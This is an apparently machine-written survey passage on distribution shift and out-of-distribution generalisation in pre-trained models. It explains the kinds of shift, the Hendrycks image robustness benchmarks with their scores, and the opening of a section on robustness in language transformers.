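# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution generalisation in pre-trained models

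## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. A distribution here means a source of examples and how often it produces each one, such as the photographs on one website or the tissue slides from one hospital. Models often lose accuracy when the source changes. A model that finds tumours in one hospital's slides may do badly on another hospital's, although the disease is the same in both places. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability to keep giving correct answers despite such a change.

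Developers of most current models first pre-train them on a large, general dataset, then adapt them to a particular job, the downstream task. Textbook accounts involve two distributions, one for training and one for use, but these models involve three: those of the pre-training data, the task data, and the data the model receives in use. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, call the source of the task data the reference distribution and the source of the data received in use the shifted distribution.

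ImageNet, a set of photographs that people labelled by hand, comes up constantly in this research. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories. Most experiments use a subset of 1,000 categories with about 1.28 million training images, sometimes for pre-training and sometimes as the downstream task.

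LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes very large sets of web images with their captions. Its best-known set, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion image-caption pairs (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). LAION withdrew the set in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it included links to suspected child abuse images, and then released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024).

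CLIP is an image-text model from OpenAI, and the name also refers to the method used to train it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 400 million images from the internet to match each image with its caption.

When a model is pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on which dataset it is compared with. For example, a model might be pre-trained on LAION-5B, fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs and tested on pencil sketches. Sketches are rare in ImageNet but common on the web, so the test set is unfamiliar relative to the fine-tuning data but familiar relative to the pre-training data. The reverse can be true of tissue slides, since the fine-tuning data may consist entirely of them while a general web crawl contains few.

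Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define an input as OOD for a given stage of training if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. Their example is a request for code in an unusual format. Pre-training may have covered such text well even though the later training on instructions did not. If the model then fails, the problem is in following the instruction rather than in missing knowledge, and it needs a different remedy.

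The definition is hard to apply because outsiders often cannot inspect the pre-training data. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on, which is one reason LAION exists. The problem is severe enough for language models that *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts with a toy case. It trains a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then introduces typos. Those typos can be treated as new to the model with a confidence that nobody could have about a model trained on the web.

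### Three ways of using a pre-trained model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pre-trained model on the task data. In full fine-tuning, every weight (adjustable number in the network) may change. Developers usually add a new final layer with one output per class, then train as usual, starting from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that this typically gives higher accuracy on the reference distribution than the alternatives. But the training objective covers only errors on the task data, so the model's behaviour on the shifted distribution is a by-product of where its weights started and how far training moved them.

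Linear probing trains only the final layer of a pre-trained model. The rest of the network stays fixed and converts each image or sentence into a list of numbers, its features. The final layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Linear probing takes little compute and preserves the pre-trained features, but it cannot add new ones. If the existing features do not separate two kinds of bird, no choice of final weights will.

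Zero-shot use requires no training on the task. The user describes the task in words, which CLIP's pre-training makes possible. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another part does the same for a text. In each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, training moved the two vectors of each true pair closer in direction and moved those of the roughly one billion false pairings further apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model returns the class whose text best matches the image. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

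The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine), and putting the name into a sentence raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, lymph node tumours and counting objects, and on most datasets it scored 10 to 25 points below a fully trained linear classifier. Because a zero-shot model is not trained on task data, a test can be OOD for it only relative to the pre-training data. The reference distribution is still useful for comparison.

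### What can change in a distribution

If x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how probable each label is given the input. Correcting for a shift is possible only if there is some restriction on how these distributions change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case in which the images stay exactly the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect this change from unlabelled images, let alone correct for it.

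Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them.

In label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), does not. For example, a disease might become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which means that the correct answer for the same input changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Handling an abrupt shift of this kind usually requires collecting new labels.

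Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups within the data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the data in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, as a mixture of domains, such as regions, hospitals or cameras. The training distribution is the sum of q_d P_d over all domains, where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the training data. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the shares change. One of their models was trained to classify land use from satellite images, including images of both the Americas and Africa. It was right on 55.3% of the test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

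Average accuracy can hide such a difference. This model would score about 53% on a test set with nine American images for every African one. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a set of defined groups. Koh and colleagues use the term domain generalisation instead when none of the test domains appear in training, as when a model moves to a new hospital. They chose datasets where the shift hurt accuracy and left out several real ones where it made no appreciable difference, so such benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often a shift does harm.

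### In-support and out-of-support shift

For pre-trained models, a more useful division cuts across the types above. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every input from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the reference distribution, and out-of-support if some inputs could not.

Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs. In the reference distribution, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. In the shifted distribution, the pattern is reversed. The model has seen indoor dogs and outdoor cats before, though rarely, yet it may still fail badly. If the two animals are equally common and the model has learned to look only at the setting, it scores 90% on the reference distribution and 10% on the shifted one. The setting is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not define it.

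Now suppose the reference photographs were all taken during the day and the shifted ones at night. This shift is out-of-support, because no night photograph could have come from the reference distribution. A model can fail here even without relying on a misleading shortcut, because training on the task did not determine how it should treat dark images.

A standard correction for covariate shift shows why support matters. It weights each training example by its probability under the shifted distribution divided by its probability under the reference distribution. Indoor dogs make up 5% of the original photographs and 45% of the new ones, so each gets a weight of 9, while each indoor cat gets a weight of one ninth. A night photograph has zero probability under the reference distribution, so the calculation divides by zero. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the weight would have to be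 infinite, and the task data contains no night photographs to weight. Information about night has to come from somewhere else, and pre-training is an obvious candidate. Support is defined against the task data, and the pre-training data may well contain plenty of photographs taken after dark. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-training helps with out-of-support shifts and hardly at all with in-support ones.

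Papers use these terms differently. If x is the whole image, both of these shifts are covariate shifts, because a dog is still labelled a dog whether it is on a sofa or in the dark. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) instead classifies spurious correlations as changes in p(y|x). That makes sense if x is the feature the model uses, because the probability that an indoor animal is a cat falls from 0.9 to 0.1. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) use a related pair of terms, diversity shift for test data from an unseen region of the input space and correlation shift for a spurious correlation that changes or reverses. In-support shift is broader than correlation shift, since it also includes changes only in how common each class is.

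The word "reasonably" in the definition also matters, because a domain with a handful of examples among millions is strictly in-support but may as well be missing for practical purposes.

### Generalising and detecting

Much of the literature labelled "OOD" is about detection, which means noticing that an input belongs to no class the model knows. If someone shows a cat and dog classifier a fox, neither answer is right, and the best response is to flag the picture. Generalisation is the different ability to give the right answer for a shifted input, such as recognising a cat photographed at night.

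Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The car needs to detect that it is outside the conditions its makers can vouch for. But the review also counts a European sign that was merely rare in the training images as OOD, and ideally the car would read that sign correctly. A system that flagged every night photograph would appear to be good at detection but would generalise to none of them. Therefore, neither high accuracy on shifted data nor good detection is evidence of the other.

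Pre-training can also help to detect out-of-distribution text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares the probability a language model gives to a text before and after fine-tuning, which helps to separate text that resembles the task data from text that does not. The evidence chapters that follow are about generalisation unless they explicitly mention detection.

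### Three meanings of "biased" pre-training data

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three different flaws in pre-training data. The data may lack a domain, such as drawings. They may contain a spurious correlation, as when nearly all the cows stand in pastures. Or they may contain too few examples of a group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) observes that a group can be underrepresented even when the attribute that distinguishes it does not predict the label. For example, photographs of animals in snow can be equally scarce for every species.

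Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give these differences a mathematical form. They divide an input into core features c, which define the label (the shape of the cow), and attributes a, which do not (the pasture). Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x) = [p(c|y) / p(c)] × [p(a|y,c) / p(a|c)] × p(y).

The first factor is the legitimate evidence and the last is the frequency of the class. Problems with attributes arise in the middle factor. Under a spurious correlation, p(a|y,c) is much larger than p(a|c) in training, so a pasture raises the model's confidence in "cow" regardless of what is in the foreground. With an under-represented group, one attribute is much more common than another within the same class, and the model's confidence drops for the rare one. For a missing domain, p(a|y,c) is zero, and the training data provide no evidence about what the model should do.

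Evidence suggests that the three flaws need different treatment. Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using over 10,000 models, and found that the methods improved robustness to some of these types of shift but not to others. Those experiments varied how models learn from the task data. A flaw in the pre-training data can do harm only if it persists through fine-tuning, and the three flaws might differ in this too. Task data can supply a missing domain, but a shortcut already present in the features may persist however many new examples are added, if the shortcut also works on those examples.

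Real datasets rarely have only one flaw. Waterbirds, a common test that places birds against land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, with 73% in the largest group and 56 images in the smallest. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance in it. Filtering can also skew web data. Schuhmann and colleagues kept an English image-caption pair for LAION-5B only if an existing CLIP model scored the match at 0.28 or higher. Their filters for English and other languages together discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. This filtering was more likely to remove the kinds of pictures that CLIP matched badly with their captions, leaving fewer of them for models later trained on LAION-5B.

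## The image benchmarks of Hendrycks and colleagues

In 2019 and 2020 Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and several groups of co-authors released eight image test sets for measuring the effects of distribution shift. Six are for models that classify images into ImageNet's categories, so ImageNet is the reference distribution and the new images are the shifted one. The other two, StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed, have their own training data. The original scores, most of which came from networks trained only on ImageNet, are now outdated. By 2025 the best models correctly classified more than 90% of the images in one test set on which early networks had scored about 2%.

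### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by corrupting ImageNet's validation photographs with software. They used 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The software adds some random variation, so the fog pattern, for example, is different in every photograph.

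Researchers are not supposed to train models on these corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it was. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions, including mud or rain on the lens, for researchers to use when tuning their methods.

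Some corruptions do more damage than others. Thick fog can hide an object, while extra brightness rarely does. To put them on a common scale, the scoring divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The corruption error for corruption c is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + E(3,c) + E(4,c) + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + A(3,c) + A(4,c) + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

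Suppose that AlexNet's error rates in fog are 62%, 72%, 80%, 88% and 98% at the five severities, and a newer model's are 40%, 50%, 62%, 72% and 84%. The sums are 400 and 308, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 308/400, or 77%. This means that it makes 77% as many mistakes as AlexNet on foggy images, while its own error rate on them averages about 62%.

The choice of baseline affects how much each corruption counts towards the mCE, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet. A model's error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's, so an improvement of one percentage point lowers the mCE more where AlexNet made few errors than where it made many.

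A model can also get a low mCE simply by being accurate overall. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the error rate on undamaged photographs from every term, for both the model and AlexNet. The numerator is then the generalisation gap (accuracy on reference test data minus accuracy on shifted test data), added up over the five severities. If the two networks in the example have error rates of 24% and 44% on undamaged photographs, the relative score for fog is (308 − 120) / (400 − 220), or 104%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but its accuracy drops slightly more from its level on undamaged photographs.

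In the paper's results, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on uncorrupted photographs, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7% and its relative mCE was 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from better overall accuracy.

Some other designs improved on this. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, was only one point better on undamaged photographs, but its mCE was 68.2% and its relative mCE 88.6%. A larger ResNeXt reached 62.2% and 80.1%. DenseNet-121 was worse than ResNet-50 on undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 25.6%, but had a lower mCE, at 73.4%. Accuracy on undamaged photographs therefore predicted accuracy on damaged ones imperfectly, even among networks trained on the same data.

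ImageNet-P consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. Its main score is the rate at which a model's top prediction changes between neighbouring frames, divided by AlexNet's rate. In sequences with small changes of scale, a ResNet-18's top prediction changed in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

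### ImageNet-A

An adversarial example is usually an image altered with small, calculated changes so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for unaltered photographs that classifiers also get wrong. Their method, adversarial filtration, is to collect a very large number of photographs and delete those that a chosen model classifies correctly.

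Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They avoided pairs that are easy to confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so that mistakes would be serious ones, like taking a Persian cat for a candle. They then downloaded photographs that users of websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled, including 81,413 from iNaturalist for the dragonfly class.

Two ResNet-50 classifiers then filtered the photographs. One had been trained further on the 200 chosen classes, and the other used 200 of its 1,000 outputs. Each classified ten crops of every photograph. A photograph was removed if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. This left 8,925 photographs of dragonflies, about 11% of the original number.

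Many of the remaining photographs produced the same few mistakes, so a second filter kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx. This left a shortlist of 1,452 dragonfly photographs, so the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 other things.

In the last step, graduate students who had memorised the classes selected by hand clear photographs that showed an object from only one class. They kept 80 dragonfly photographs, roughly one in every thousand downloaded, and could have kept hundreds more with more time.

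The finished ImageNet-A set has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from their graduate students' performance that humans get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

A score on ImageNet-A does not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the procedure removes nearly all the ordinary photographs. The 11% of dragonfly photographs that passed the first filter doesn't estimate this either. A network had ten chances to get each photograph right, which lowers the figure, and some users had presumably mislabelled their insects, which raises it.

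The researchers looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and noticed recurring kinds of error. Networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and often seemed to classify images by colour or texture. For different pictures of the same swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Several of these errors suggest that the networks relied on spurious features.

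Few of the remedies they tried helped much. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. Of several methods for altering the training images, the best was CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another and raised accuracy to 7.3%. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%, so the difficulty of these photographs does not come from a single pattern that a network can learn from 6,000 examples. Pre-training on Places365, a large collection of scenes, gave 1.56%, and pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection, gave 11.4%. Changes to the network itself could help more. One redesigned ResNet with 152 layers reached 22.4% without additional data.

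### ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O comes from the same paper but tests detection instead of generalisation. Hendrycks and colleagues took the full ImageNet collection, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. A *Tyrannosaurus rex* is a typical case, because the standard classes include the triceratops but not the T. rex. After a manual check, 2,000 images remained.

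This test flags an image as being of an unknown class when the model's confidence in its top prediction falls below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are of unknown classes, and recall is the share of all unknown-class images that the test flags. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%, while a random one scores 16.67% because 2,000 of the 12,000 test images are of unknown classes and the other 10,000 are ordinary validation images.

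ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than chance, which is not surprising because the images were selected using a network of the same type. But other designs did little better, and the strongest of the redesigned ResNets reached only 23.9%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised ResNet-50's score to 21.9%, but even this small gain is hard to interpret because ImageNet-21K contains the supposedly unknown classes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended the test only for models trained on the 1,000 standard classes, which would exclude most current pre-trained models.

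### ImageNet-R

ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected the kinds of images that those instructions excluded. Their dataset, ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly on Flickr, with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers then selected the images that showed the intended class, and graduate students checked the results. Relative to ImageNet this is largely an out-of-support shift, although a few classes, such as the triceratops, already had many renditions in the training data.

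ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, a generalisation gap of 56 points. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered the error on renditions only to 62.8%. That dataset supplied about ten times as many labelled images, but they too were photographs. Pre-training on about a billion Instagram images lowered it much more, but Instagram has plenty of drawings, so the model may have already seen images like the renditions.

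Training on distorted copies of the photographs, known as data augmentation, was more effective. AugMix, an earlier method by Hendrycks and others, randomly combines simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through a neural network designed to compress or enlarge images, after damaging that network by, for instance, setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The object usually stays recognisable, but its colours and textures change in ways that simple operations do not produce. AugMix lowered the error on renditions to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. This fits the view that standard networks depend heavily on texture, and that scrambling it in training makes them use shape more.

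These results also show why the gap is a poor measure on its own. The ResNet-50 with the smallest gap, 43.5 points, had been trained to resist adversarial alterations. It got 25.1% of the photographs and 68.6% of the renditions wrong, both worse than the ordinary network. Its gap was smaller only because its accuracy fell more on photographs than on renditions.

### StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed

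Moving from photographs to cartoons changes many things at once. StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed are more controlled. Each image has a record of where or how it was taken, so researchers can vary one recorded attribute while keeping the others the same.

StreetView StoreFronts contains Google Street View pictures of business fronts, to be sorted into 20 types of business, such as bakery or pharmacy. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a newer camera system. ResNet-50 got 27.2% of similar test images wrong. Its error was 28.6% on images from the older camera, 27.7% on images from 2017, 28.3% on images from 2018, and 56.7% on images from France.

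French shops differ from North American ones in architecture and storefront design, but the researchers found no consistent visible differences between cameras or years. Data augmentation barely affected the result. AugMix, the best method, reduced the error in France to 55.4%, and it also lowered the error in North America by about half a point. The researchers could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, so they tested no remedies other than data augmentation. The experiment doesn't show whether pre-training would have helped in France, although a large web dataset might well include French shops.

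DeepFashion Remixed tests clothing recognition. A picture can show several garments, so the model must produce a list of labels. The score, mean average precision, measures how well the model ranks pictures that contain a given type of garment above pictures that do not, averaged over all types. The 48,000 training images all have the same settings for garment size, how much of the garment is hidden, viewpoint and zoom. Eight test sets each change one of these settings.

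ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on pictures like those in training and an average of 55.1 on the eight shifted sets. Its score fell only slightly for large garments (73.0) and strong zoom (73.3), but much further for small garments (39.4) and heavily hidden ones (41.2).

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised the two main figures by 3.2 points each, to 80.8 and 58.3, so the gap stayed at 22.5. *The Many Faces of Robustness* counts this as no improvement in robustness, since the gain on shifted pictures was no larger than the gain on familiar ones. But about half of the total gain over the eight tests came from just one, pictures of clothes that nobody was wearing, where the score rose from 50.5 to 63.0. A plausible explanation is that ImageNet-21K has many pictures of clothes lying flat or on hangers, though the researchers did not examine this.

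### Real Blurry Images

ImageNet-C's corruptions are artificial, and other researchers had argued that gains on synthetic tests do not carry over to natural shifts. Real Blurry Images is a small test of that argument for blur. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared error rates on these photographs with average error rates on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on both. ResNet-50 misclassified 65% of the synthetic images and 58.7% of the real ones. With ImageNet-21K pre-training, the error rates were 59% and 54.8%, and with AugMix and DeepAugment together they were 45% and 51.7%. Adversarial training increased both error rates.

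However, the combined augmentation reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur, so ImageNet-C correctly showed an improvement but overstated its size. With 1,000 photographs, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of methods within a point of each other is largely due to chance. The check covers only blur and provides no direct evidence about the simulated snow, fog or sensor noise.

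### No method helped everywhere

*The Many Faces of Robustness* compared four general ways of making a network more robust: enlarging it, adding self-attention (components that help a network relate distant parts of an image), augmenting the training data, and pre-training on more data. In the summary below, a plus marks evidence of a benefit, and a minus marks evidence of no benefit or of harm.

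| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pre-training | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

Every row has at least one minus, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method consistently improved robustness. They recommended testing new methods on several kinds of shift, and testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The pattern makes some sense, because augmentation changes textures and fine detail, and it helped most on the tests where those differ from the training data. It did not help with the shift to French architecture, which is not a change in texture.

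The researchers call the table highly simplified, and some of its plus and minus signs depend on the cutoff they chose. Larger networks get a plus on ImageNet-A for raising accuracy from 2.2% to 6.1%. Augmentation gets a minus there because AugMix and DeepAugment together reached only 3.9%. However, CutMix, which they left out of the comparison, had reached 7.3% in the earlier paper.

The column of minuses under DeepFashion Remixed also has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps none of the methods helps with changes of size, viewpoint or occlusion. Or the task itself may be the difficulty, since this is the only one of the tests in which an image can have several labels. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by a co-author of both benchmark papers, takes the second view and describes the result as a failure to generalise to the multi-label setting.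 DeepFashion Remixed differs from the ImageNet tests in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

For pre-training, the sizes of the effects are more informative than their signs. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 65.8% and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A about fivefold, but it reduced error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. An average over the tests would have hidden that the benefit ranged from large to negligible depending on the shift.

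### How much ImageNet-A depends on ResNet-50

The most obvious objection to ImageNet-A is that one type of network determined its contents. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with ResNet-50 because it was widely used, and deleted every one it classified correctly. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists ResNet-50's accuracy on the finished set as 0.00%. Because this figure results from the filter, it can't be used to compare ResNet-50 with other networks.

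The photographs are hard for other networks as well as ResNet-50, so much of their difficulty is shared between designs. DenseNet-121 scored only 2%. DeiT, a vision transformer, processes an image as a set of patches and does not use the convolutions that ResNets are built on. Its small version scored 19.0% and a larger one 28.2%, better than most ResNets but far below DeiT's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

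In rankings on ImageNet-A, a network that tends to make the same mistakes as ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage to one that makes different mistakes, even if the two would do equally well on hard photographs chosen neutrally. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 network designs with the same settings for *Robust ART*. ResNeXt-101, a close relative of ResNet-50, came first on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-O. On ImageNet-A it came second to Swin-B, a transformer that came fifth on ordinary photographs.

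This is what we would expect if the filter penalised models related to ResNet, but it is far from proof. Swin-B may be better at cluttered scenes, and ResNeXt-101 came first on ImageNet-O, where the images were also filtered with a ResNet-50. A more direct test would be to repeat the filtering with a transformer and compare the two rankings.

Li and colleagues also examined what makes the photographs hard, and found that the object is often small and the background cluttered or unusual. For example, stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. The researchers built object detectors, which first locate an object and then classify it, around standard networks. With larger input images, one ResNeXt-101 scored 7.4% as a plain classifier and 22.3% inside a detector. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network, scored 38.1% and 45.7%.

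The detectors had an advantage because they learned from ImageNet photographs on which people had marked the object's position. Still, the size of the gain suggests that ImageNet-A partly measures the ability to find the object. Finding the object is not the only difficulty, since classifiers still did much worse than people when Li and colleagues cropped the photographs by hand to remove most of the background.

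### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Current pre-trained models have made most of these results obsolete. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of CLIP-style models that Meta trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, and compares them with others such as Google's SigLIP 2. *DINOv3* (2025), also from Meta, describes a model trained on images without captions or labels, and tests it by linear probing on ImageNet.

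| Model | Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2020 results) | trained on ImageNet | 2.2 | 36.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | zero-shot | 90.5 | 96.6 |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | zero-shot | 92.6 | 96.5 |
| DINOv3 | linear probing | 86.9 | 91.1 |

The two zero-shot scores on ImageNet-A are close to the original estimate of human performance. On ImageNet-R, the same models get about 3.5% of the renditions wrong, less than half of ResNet-50's error rate on ordinary photographs of those classes. The scores alone cannot show how much of this is due to better generalisation and how much to similar pictures in the pre-training data.

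The largest Perception Encoder scores 85.4% on the standard ImageNet test, 7 points less than on ImageNet-A, but this does not show that hard photographs have become easier than ordinary ones. The standard test has 1,000 classes, including pairs of dog breeds that most people could not tell apart, while ImageNet-A's 200 classes were chosen to avoid such pairs.

The method of adaptation also seems to matter. *DINOv3* includes linear-probing results for the largest Perception Encoder. Its accuracy was higher than in zero-shot use on the standard ImageNet test (89.3%), but lower on ImageNet-A (89.0%) and ImageNet-R (92.2%). SigLIP 2 showed the same pattern. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two papers with different test procedures, but it suggests that training even a final layer on ImageNet photographs can improve accuracy on similar photographs while reducing it on other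 images.

ImageNet-A still separates models better than ImageNet-R. The smallest Perception Encoder, with about 0.1 billion parameters in its image network, scores 62.4% on ImageNet-A and 88.7% on ImageNet-R. The middle version, with 0.3 billion, scores 89.0% and 95.2%. Size may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the larger versions also use higher-resolution images, which should help with the small objects that Li and colleagues described.

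Researchers still use the older sets. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) includes ImageNet-A in an audit of image-text models, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) groups ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R as shifted versions of ImageNet. The leading models score above 90% on ImageNet-A and above 96% on ImageNet-R, which leaves little room to distinguish them, and some of the remaining errors may be labelling mistakes.

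## The language benchmark and what it found about pre-trained transformers

Pre-training gave mixed results on the image benchmarks but clearer gains in the first broad test on text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared older language models with pre-trained transformers, networks that process text by relating its words to one another. When the source of the text changed, the transformers usually lost much less accuracy. Losses were larger on later benchmarks, which used larger changes. It is often impossible to tell whether a test set is unfamiliar to a current language model.

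### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Each test keeps the task the same and changes where the text comes from. Hendrycks and colleagues either split a dataset by its metadata, such as the type of restaurant under review, or paired it with a similar dataset from another source.

| Data | Task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | Short reviews by experts, or full-length ones by the public |
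| Yelp | Decide whether a restaurant review is positive | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese food |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Five categories of clothing, plus music and films |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are in meaning | Two sources of news text and two of captions |
| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN or the Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Telephone calls, face-to-face conversations or letters |

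The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag of words, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. Six others used word2vec or GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from large collections of text. These models combined the embeddings using an average, a convolutional network or an LSTM (a network that reads a text one word at a time). Another model was an older question-answering system. The other five were transformers: BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa (similar to BERT but with more pre-training data), ALBERT (a version with far fewer weights) and DistilBERT (a small model trained to imitate BERT). The researchers fine-tuned the transformers on the task data in the usual way.

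### Losses on shifted text

The scores below are first for data like the training data, then for shifted data. STS-B scores are correlations with the correct ratings, multiplied by 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data → shifted test data | LSTM with word2vec | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B: image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
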